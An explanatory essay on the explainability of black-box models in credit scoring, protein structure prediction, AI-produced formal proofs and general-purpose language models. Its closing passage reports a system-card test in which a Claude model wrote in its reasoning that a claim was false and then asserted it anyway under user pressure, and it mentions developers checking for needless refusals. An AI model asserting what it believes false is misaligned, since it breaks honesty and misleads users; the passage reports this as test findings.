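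It is unclear when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no system falls under the article until December 2027. No court seems to have settled the point.

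### Reasons from a three-feature score

Traditional credit scores add up points, which makes it fairly easy to find the principal reasons for a refusal. Suppose a lender scores applicants on their payment history, how much of their card limits they use and how long they have had credit. The pass mark is 90, and an applicant named Ben gets 65. Under the regulation's commentary, the lender may compare Ben's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The factors on which he falls furthest short are the reasons for refusing him.

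| Factor | Ben | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 42 | 12 |
| Card use | 20 | 28 | 8 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 18 | 3 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 91 | 26 | 110 | 45 |

By this method, the main reason for Ben's refusal is payment history, followed by card use. But the commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants. The main reason is then card use, followed by length of credit history, and payment history comes last. If the lender gives only two reasons, the letter then leaves out payment history, although neither Ben's file nor the score has changed.

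This could easily happen with real applicants. In the example, many of the people just above the pass mark are young, with short but clean credit records and credit cards close to their limits. Ben compares well with them on everything except missed payments. Both lists are accurate answers to different questions, and Ben can't tell from the letter which question the lender asked.

Ben can't learn from either list how to get approved. If applicants with no card balance get 50 points for card use, he could gain 30 points by paying off his cards and pass with a score of 95. Repairing his payment history might take years. The lender could work out these options from the same table, but Regulation B doesn't require it to.

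### Shapley values for black boxes

In a black box model, a factor has no fixed number of points, because its effect may depend on the other factors. Lenders can handle this with Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the team is the set of inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and a baseline prediction.

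Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for a typical applicant. A recent missed payment alone raises this to 20%, and credit cards near their limits alone raise it to 14%, but the two together raise it to 34%. A short credit history always adds 2 points. Carla has all three problems, so her predicted risk is 36%, which is 26 points above the typical applicant's.

The missed payment adds 10 points if we count it before the full cards and 20 if we count it afterwards. Its Shapley value is the average over every possible order, which is 15. The full cards add 4 points or 14, so their value is 9, and the short history gets 2. The three values add up to the full 26 points. The missed payment is therefore the principal reason. In general, for n inputs, the value of input j is

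φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs take the applicant's values. The sum covers every such set, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

If the model just adds up points, there are no interactions, and the Shapley value of each factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline average. So with all applicants as the baseline, Shapley values reproduce the shortfalls in the right-hand column of Ben's table. This makes them a natural extension of the older method, and Hall and colleagues recommended them in 2019 as a convenient way to rank reasons for refusal letters. They also noted that Shapley values come from the trained model itself, which is an advantage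 over explanations that use a simpler model to imitate a black box.

They inherit the problem of the baseline, though. Changing the comparison group can reorder Carla's reasons just as it reordered Ben's.

They also need a rule for what the model should assume about the inputs that aren't in S. One option is to take those values from other applicants at random. This may produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them. The other option is to use values that are likely given the known inputs. But if two inputs always move together and the model uses only one, this method splits that input's contribution equally between them. A refusal letter could then name a factor that the lender never scored, which Regulation B prohibits.

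Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used 13 real and 9 artificial datasets to test how much of a model's behaviour such explanations capture. They converted each explanation into a curve for every input, added up the curves, and measured how well the total reproduced the model's predictions for new cases. Where the inputs were independent, SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one input. On real data, where inputs were related, SHAP did best. Some popular measures of explanation quality even gave better scores to a deliberately damaged explanation.

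A lender could use this test for the kind of check the CFPB asked for in its endnote. But the test averages over many applicants, so a good result doesn't establish that Carla's letter is right.

A refusal letter may accurately state the model's reason even when the prediction is wrong. Hall and colleagues trained a model on credit card data and found that it relied too heavily on the customer's most recent repayment. It often failed to predict that people who had recently paid late would go on to pay on time. Such a customer could be refused by mistake and still receive an accurate reason, "recent late payment". The customer could not discover this fault from the letter, but the developers could find it by comparing predictions with outcomes.

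### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid these problems by using models that people can understand. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019 and became the best-known case for interpretable models.

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the reader usually can't tell which ones.

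Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin warns that an explanation can match a system's outputs but misdescribe how the system produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could have helped to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. In that case, a judge who read "high risk because the defendant is black" would be badly misinformed about how COMPAS worked, though the disparity in the scores could still be real and important.

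The argument from faithfulness is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model and weaker against a claim about one decision. If a lender tells an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have been enough for approval, it can check this by running the model with that change, however complicated the model is. Rudin separately objects that such statements don't help anyone combine the score with information the model lacks. For instance, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Judges could learn this from a list of inputs, but they would need a readable model to see how much the missing fact should change the score.

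Complicated models also create more chances for mistakes. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, some of which staff enter by hand. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a form would have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. With three entries, the chance would be about 3%.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Rudin thinks companies have little reason to look for such models, since it is hard to charge for a rule short enough to fit on an index card. The milder version seems easy to defend because it would take some of the lender's analysts' time and give regulators a figure they would otherwise have to guess.

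### How much accuracy simplicity costs

Rudin's proposal would matter little if readable models were much less accurate. In Rudin's view, the trade-off between readability and accuracy is a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. Rudin writes that simple and complicated methods often perform about the same on such data once it has been prepared well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved performance much more by reading their models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

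The best-known example is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on these records are similar to those of COMPAS.

That counts against COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Rearrest is also hard for anyone to predict. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was correct in about 65% of cases, and a formula using only age and previous convictions in about 67%. When the available facts predict the outcome this poorly,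 a complicated model has little room to improve on a simple one.

The short list makes the rules easy to argue about. Anyone can see that it predicts arrest for an 18-year-old man with no record but not for an 18-year-old woman. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would forbid a lender from using such a rule, and a regulator could establish the violation by reading one line of the list.

In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO held a competition in which teams were supposed to build black-box models and then explain them. FICO released records of about 10,000 applicants for loans secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each, and asked teams to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. Rudin's team at Duke University found that a neural network and simple statistical models differed in accuracy by 1 percentage point or less, so it submitted a readable model instead.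 The model combined small scores for matters such as late payments into an overall risk, and FICO gave the entry a special award.

Larger comparisons have since qualified the claim without overturning it. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia records, with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets that Nick Erickson and colleagues released the same year, ranks the additive model it includes below the best boosted trees and neural networks. Also in 2025, researchers published TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which beat carefully tuned older methods on small datasets. Those older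 methods were mostly black boxes too, so the accuracy gap between readable models and the best black boxes may now be wider than when Rudin wrote.

These results are compatible, because a method can rank lower on average while losing very little on most datasets. A lender can't tell from a ranking how large the loss would be on its own applicants. For a lender with a million applicants a year, even 1 percentage point of accuracy amounts to 10,000 decisions, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid. London's argument about the patients whom a simpler model misses also applies to these people, though a refused loan is usually less serious than a missed diagnosis.

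### When full transparency is inefficient

*Unpacking the Black Box*, by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, examines this trade-off with an economic model of a regulator and a lender whose aims differ. For example, the lender might care less than the regulator about refusing people who would repay. The regulator can require a model simple enough to read completely, or allow a complex one and learn only a limited amount about it. The paper shows that requiring the simple model is inefficient if the two sides' aims don't differ too much and the complex model performs sufficiently better.

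To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose a simple model is worth 100 to society and a complex one would be worth 112 if the lender used it as the regulator wished. If the lender can exploit the complexity and the resulting loss to society is 5, the complex model is still worth 107, and the regulator should allow it. If the loss is 20, the complex model is worth only 92, and the regulator should insist on the simple one. If a good audit reduced that loss from 20 to 8, the complex model would be worth 104, and the regulator should allow it.

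Blattner and colleagues find that regulators of complex credit models should usually examine the specific issue on which the lender's aims diverge from the regulator's, such as a racial disparity or too many refusals, rather than ask for a general summary of which inputs matter most on average. In an application to consumer lending data, complex models with this targeted oversight did better than fully transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator.

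This is a good argument against banning all black boxes from lending. It conflicts less with Rudin's proposal, which forbids a black box only when a readable model does equally well. The remaining disagreement is about how often that happens and how close the two models' performance must be to count as equal.

Their model also concerns what a regulator needs to know. A lender could pass every targeted audit and still refuse Aisha because of a clerical error. Regulators could ask for audits of the lender's model and also make the lender show Aisha her data, but neither should replace the other.

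### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Some critics think all of this holds machines to a higher standard than people. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer can give reasons, but psychologists have found that people are often wrong about what caused their own judgements, and no one demands to examine the officer's brain. On this view, we should require the same kind of reasons for an algorithm's decision as for a person's, and demanding to see the algorithm's inner workings is a double standard. Huang and Grote describe later critics who argue that a right to explanation can require more transparency than service companies, governments or even scientists normally provide.

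In American lending, the written rule is the same for human and algorithmic decisions. Regulation B requires a lender that relies on human judgement to give the factors that the decision-maker actually reviewed. If an applicant passes the credit scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The 2022 circular applied the same rule to complex algorithms, and did not require lenders to publish their models. Rudin's proposal would hold models to a stricter standard than people, since nobody would forbid a bank to employ a loan officer whose judgement it can't inspect.

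Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. Lending provides at least one reason to agree. An applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but if most banks buy the same score, a mistake in it will count against the applicant at all of them. A fault in a widely used model can also affect millions of people before anyone notices, which justifies more effort to look for one.

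However, a higher standard can also harm applicants. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 people who would repay, and loan officers wrongly refuse 80. If a strict rule on explanations makes the bank go back to using officers, 30 more of every 1,000 such people are refused, and the reasons they get may be no more faithful. Whether the rule helps applicants overall depends on how many of the model's 50 could have used a proper explanation to get the decision reversed. None of the studies here measured this, but a lender could do so by giving fuller explanations to a random half of the people it refuses and counting successful appeals in each half.

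Machines are also easier to check than people, so some stricter demands on them are reasonable because lenders can meet them. If an applicant suspects that a missed payment from six years ago caused the refusal, the bank can remove it from the file and run the model again. A loan officer would struggle to judge the file afresh without that payment, having already seen it and refused the loan.

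## Protein structures and computer-checked proofs that are correct but not understood

Scientists who use machine learning can often check an output without going back to the model, whereas a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A biologist can compare a predicted protein structure with X-ray measurements, and a small program can check a mathematical proof step by step. In both fields, experts now accept results from black boxes as correct. Many of them still want an explanation, because understanding is a large part of why they do science. Doshi-Velez and Kim count understanding among the goals that nobody can completely specify.

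### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, typically because it involves growing a crystal of the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids.

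The 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, also uses related proteins from other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn such clues into coordinates by training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined, but nobody can follow in detail how it combines the clues.

The main test of protein structure prediction is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. Teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experiments. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported that in the 2020 contest AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width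 of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The assessors of the 2024 contest wrote in 2025 that predicting the overall fold of a single compact unit of protein was nearly a solved problem, since entrants had missed none of them. They still found errors in irregular stretches and in proteins that change shape when they bind to something.

AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. For each amino acid, it predicts how its structure would score on a test that compares distances to nearby atoms with those found by experiment. The score is the average of the percentages of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, so it runs from 0 to 100. DeepMind advises users to treat the predicted shape as very reliable where the predicted score is above 90, and not to rely on it where the score is below 50. Many low scores are still informative, because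 they fall on parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

A high score at every position doesn't guarantee that the whole structure is right. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves with a floppy link between them. AlphaFold may predict the shape of each half almost perfectly, but not how the halves are positioned relative to each other. It therefore produces a second estimate, which gives the expected error in one amino acid's position when the predicted and real structures are lined up at another. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug would fit between the halves needs this second estimate, because a picture that shows only the position scores can be badly misleading.

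The confidence scores are useful but too optimistic for some purposes. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with X-ray data and found that even the most confident parts had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. About 10% of these parts were too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. The researchers recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis.

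AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind other molecules, but the evidence for these predictions is weaker. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested it and similar programs on 2,600 complexes published after the programs' training cutoff, and found that accuracy fell sharply for complexes unlike those in the training data. The same year, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the pocket in which one protein holds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They replaced the amino acids that grip the ATP with ones that couldn't, or with bulky ones that filled the space. The programs often put the ATP in the pocket anyway. Apparently the programs had learned where ATP usually goes in such proteins, but much less about what holds it there.

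Newer systems may have narrowed this gap. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with unfamiliar complexes. But the company has kept the method secret, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment with the altered pocket.

### What biologists do with a structure

Crystallographers use predicted protein structures to interpret their X-ray experiments. A detector records the brightness of each scattered ray but not its phase (where the wave is in its cycle), which researchers need to calculate the structure. A roughly correct prediction supplies approximate phases, which researchers improve by adjusting the predicted structure until it fits the measurements. A badly wrong prediction usually won't fit, so the experiment also checks the prediction.

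Other biologists use AlphaFold to choose which experiment to run. Andrea Pauli's team in Vienna used it to study how sperm attach to eggs, by looking for sperm proteins that might fit together. AlphaFold predicted that Tmem81 joins two other proteins known to matter for fertilisation. The team then bred male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 and found them infertile. Nobody needed to know why AlphaFold had made this prediction, because the evidence for the protein's role came from the animal experiments.

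*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Eamon Duede, defends this kind of use in general. Duede argues that a network's opacity is a problem only when its output has to serve as the justification for a finding. If scientists use the output to decide where to look and then establish the finding in some other way, the opacity doesn't weaken it. Duede was responding to critics who had argued that nobody is justified in believing an output if nobody can follow how the network reached it.

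One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of its geometry. They then ranked the measurements by their effect on the prediction, and three stood out. The mathematicians guessed a formula relating these three to the signature, found counterexamples, and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't use the network. Post-hoc explanations like this ranking are too unreliable to justify a diagnosis, but here an unfaithful one would only have wasted the mathematicians' time.

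Duede's argument fits the fertility experiment better than it fits most of AlphaFold's output. DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories have determined roughly a quarter of a million by experiment. Laboratories will never test most of the predictions. Anyone who relies on an untested one is trusting AlphaFold's past accuracy and its confidence scores, much as a clinic trusts an eye-screening program after a good trial. That can be reasonable, but the justification then does depend on how similar the new protein is to the tested ones, and the ATP experiment puts that similarity in doubt.

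### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained about folding

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but biologists would also like to know how the protein folds into it. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, it would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet real proteins often fold in less than a second. So a protein can't fold by trying shapes at random, and something must guide the process. This puzzle dates from the 1960s.

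In 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether structure predictors had learned anything about how proteins fold. They compared the series of intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce on the way to a final prediction with laboratory evidence about folding. These shapes contained some information about the folding route, but predicted it less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. They also didn't match the intermediates seen in experiments or the speed of folding.

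Also in 2022, however, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found some evidence to the contrary. They gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein without any of the evolutionary clues, and its confidence was a good guide to which candidates were close to the protein's real shape. They concluded that it had learned something like the physical energy that makes one shape more stable than another. This is compatible with the first result, since a network could learn to recognise a stable shape without learning how a protein chain folds into it.

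DeepMind and its partners warn that AlphaFold isn't validated for predicting the effect of mutations, and that it may predict a normal structure for a protein that a single mutation would cause to unfold. A doctor who wants to know why a mutation causes disease may therefore get a structure that doesn't explain it.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people blame opacity too much for this sort of limit. Sullivan thinks scientists can gain understanding from a model they can't follow if they have good evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. The bigger obstacle is a lack of such evidence, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty. For example, a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can support understanding because doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to the disease.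 A network meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces may be no more opaque, but it can't support understanding because nobody has shown that it responds to anything about orientation rather than to grooming or the style of the photograph.

AlphaFold fits this account quite well. CASP provides strong evidence connecting a protein's predicted shape to its real one, so biologists can use the shape to explain what the protein does, for instance why one molecule fits it and another doesn't. They have hardly any evidence connecting the network's intermediate steps to the steps of folding. The network's opacity still matters, because somebody would have to extract a theory of folding from it to find out whether it contains one, and a more readable network would make this much easier.

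### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can get a stronger check than any experiment. They can write a proof as a computer file in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the file. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof. An AI system may make thousands of mistakes while searching for a proof, but a file that a sound kernel accepts contains none of them. Katz and colleagues' proofs about neural networks were less certain because they relied on rounded arithmetic.

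The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes" by mistake. The proof is then a single line, n = 1 + (n − 1), and the kernel correctly accepts it, although it shows nothing about primes. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which can be trivial or very hard, as three results from late 2026 show.

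The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is an easy case. It concerns the zeta function, which equals

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other values of s. The hypothesis is that ζ(s) is zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. It controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It takes up about 17 million lines of Lean.

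The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement and not an easier one. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers ran several separate kernels, two of which have been proved never to accept a false proof. They also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

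The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind must carry some smaller closed part of an infinite-dimensional space into itself. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of the space while preserving sums and multiples. For example, the rule that shifts a list of numbers one place to the right always produces a list that starts with zero, so it carries the set of lists that start with zero into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that some operators of this kind have no such part.

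Mathematicians had known for decades that such operators exist on Banach spaces, a broader class. The open question was about Hilbert spaces, where distances and angles work much as in ordinary geometry. If the formal statement had been about Banach spaces instead, the proof would only have repeated an old result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every definition in the Lean statement, confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, and then ran the proof through three kernels.

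### Whether the theorem is the one announced

The quantum Yang–Mills problem was much harder to state. Physicists use the theory to describe forces inside the atom, and its predictions match experiments very closely, but nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) without approximations. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI had proved this for the pure theory, which describes the carriers of the force without the matter they act on. The company asked five physicists to review the proof. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten.

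Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) give the committee's account in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard part was deciding whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

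Some experts think the theorem is still weaker than OpenAI implied. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that Jaffe and Witten's description excludes existence proofs based on compactness, unless they come with further properties of the result. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations stays within bounds, so some selection from it must settle down to a limit, but it needn't show that there is only one limit. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stays within bounds, and picking every other term gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on which term you start from. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges that it doesn't show that the infinite-volume limit is unique. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept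 the theorem and disagree about what to call it.

The written version of a proof can also differ from the one the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean file. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But mathematicians were reading the paper to learn how the checked proof works, and nothing in its fluent prose showed that it didn't explain that proof faithfully.

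### What mathematicians and physicists still want

Reading Alpöge's proof would take more than 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. Alpöge has said that he released it before mastering much of the mathematics around it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, told reporters he was "super excited" that the problem was solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also said that nobody yet fully understands it. The Yang–Mills committee likewise said that it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages of ordinary prose that came with the Yang–Mills proof.

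For some purposes, it hardly matters whether anyone understands a proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so the guarantee now holds, and people can use the test without understanding the proof.

But few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao of UCLA said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. If he is right, the most valuable part of the proof is somewhere in those 17 million lines, and people have only begun to extract it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft guide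 to the methods, and other researchers are working on shorter explanations.

The geometer William Thurston gave the best-known defence of this attitude in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the result was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

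He had also seen a field shrink when its results came faster than people could understand them. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and he heard that mathematicians were advising students to stay away because he was using up its open problems. His papers gave the results but did not explain the way of thinking behind them. When he later made a breakthrough in three-dimensional geometry, he put much of his effort into teaching people to think as he did and left plenty for them to prove, and that field flourished.

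A machine can solve a field's open problems much faster than Thurston did. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of their prospects. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas says students used to learn the concepts by working through calculations, and that it isn't clear how they will learn them if AI does that work.

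Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because of its predictions, so for them a proof that it exists adds little unless it also teaches them something. Witten called OpenAI's result a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Understanding can also lead to discoveries that accurate prediction would miss. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. The equations implied the existence of waves that nobody had looked for, which later became the basis of radio. A system trained to predict the existing measurements might have been just as accurate without suggesting that such waves existed.

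All these complaints are about the output. Someone could learn exactly how Claude searches for proofs without understanding this proof any better. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* distinguishes understanding a system from understanding its output for the same reason, and most research on explaining neural networks addresses only how the system works.

### A conference that requires an explanation

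STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to come with a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and the organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

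In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute talk on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors got past the difficulties. At least one author must be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to generate the presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

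STOC can therefore reject a correct and important theorem because nobody can explain it. This makes more sense for a conference, whose purpose is for people to learn from each other, than for a hospital, where a patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not anyone understands it. A rejected paper is also still public, since STOC posts every submission. But the video is a weak test, because nobody can interrupt it with a question and an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. STOC calls its new policies experiments.

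### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this "absolutely unacceptable" for a field whose aim is understanding. But he also thinks tools, quite possibly AI systems, could break such solutions into manageable pieces, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026).

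Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at DeepMind tried something like this with chess in a 2025 study. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The researchers tried to pass on a few of the network's ideas rather than explain all of it.

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. They looked for simple weighted sums of these numbers that were higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one, and treated each such sum as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on examples of it, chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. The concept also had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, so that grandmasters would be unlikely to know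 it already.

Four grandmasters each chose moves in a set of positions without help, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first. The researchers never put the concepts into words, so the players had to work them out from examples, and their comments suggested that they had partly done so.

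This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions in the final set.

Kim accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. Finding better moves is enough for a grandmaster, but a scientist who could solve more problems without being able to tell colleagues how would probably not be satisfied.

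## General-purpose language models, which have no full specification

Claude is a large language model, a neural network that first learned to predict text and then, through further training, to act as an assistant. It can write mathematical proofs, answer tax questions, write software and talk to people who are lonely. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is right, but nobody has written down what would count as a right answer in all the other cases. Claude's developers can measure how well it does any task they know how to mark, but people also use it for tasks the developers never thought of.

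Both of Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemptions are hard to claim for a general-purpose language model. One is for systems whose bad outputs have no significant consequences, but a language model's mistake may be harmless or fatal, depending on the question. The other is for well-validated systems, and it works best for a system with a stated use, such as finding more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes, whereas a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses to validate.

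Its developers also use prose to describe the conduct they want. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a "constitution" setting out the values it wants Claude to have, and uses other AI models to score Claude's behaviour. One fault they check for is refusing requests that are not, on balance, likely to cause harm, and two careful people could easily disagree about which requests those are. Another example comes from a system card, the report on testing that a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards) describes a test of 904 prompts that pushed the model to contradict its own stated beliefs. Mythos 5.1 gave in more often than other recent Claude models. In some cases it wrote in its reasoning that a claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, was false, and then asserted the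 claim anyway because doing so seemed to cause little harm. A novelist might want the model to do this, though a teacher probably wouldn't.

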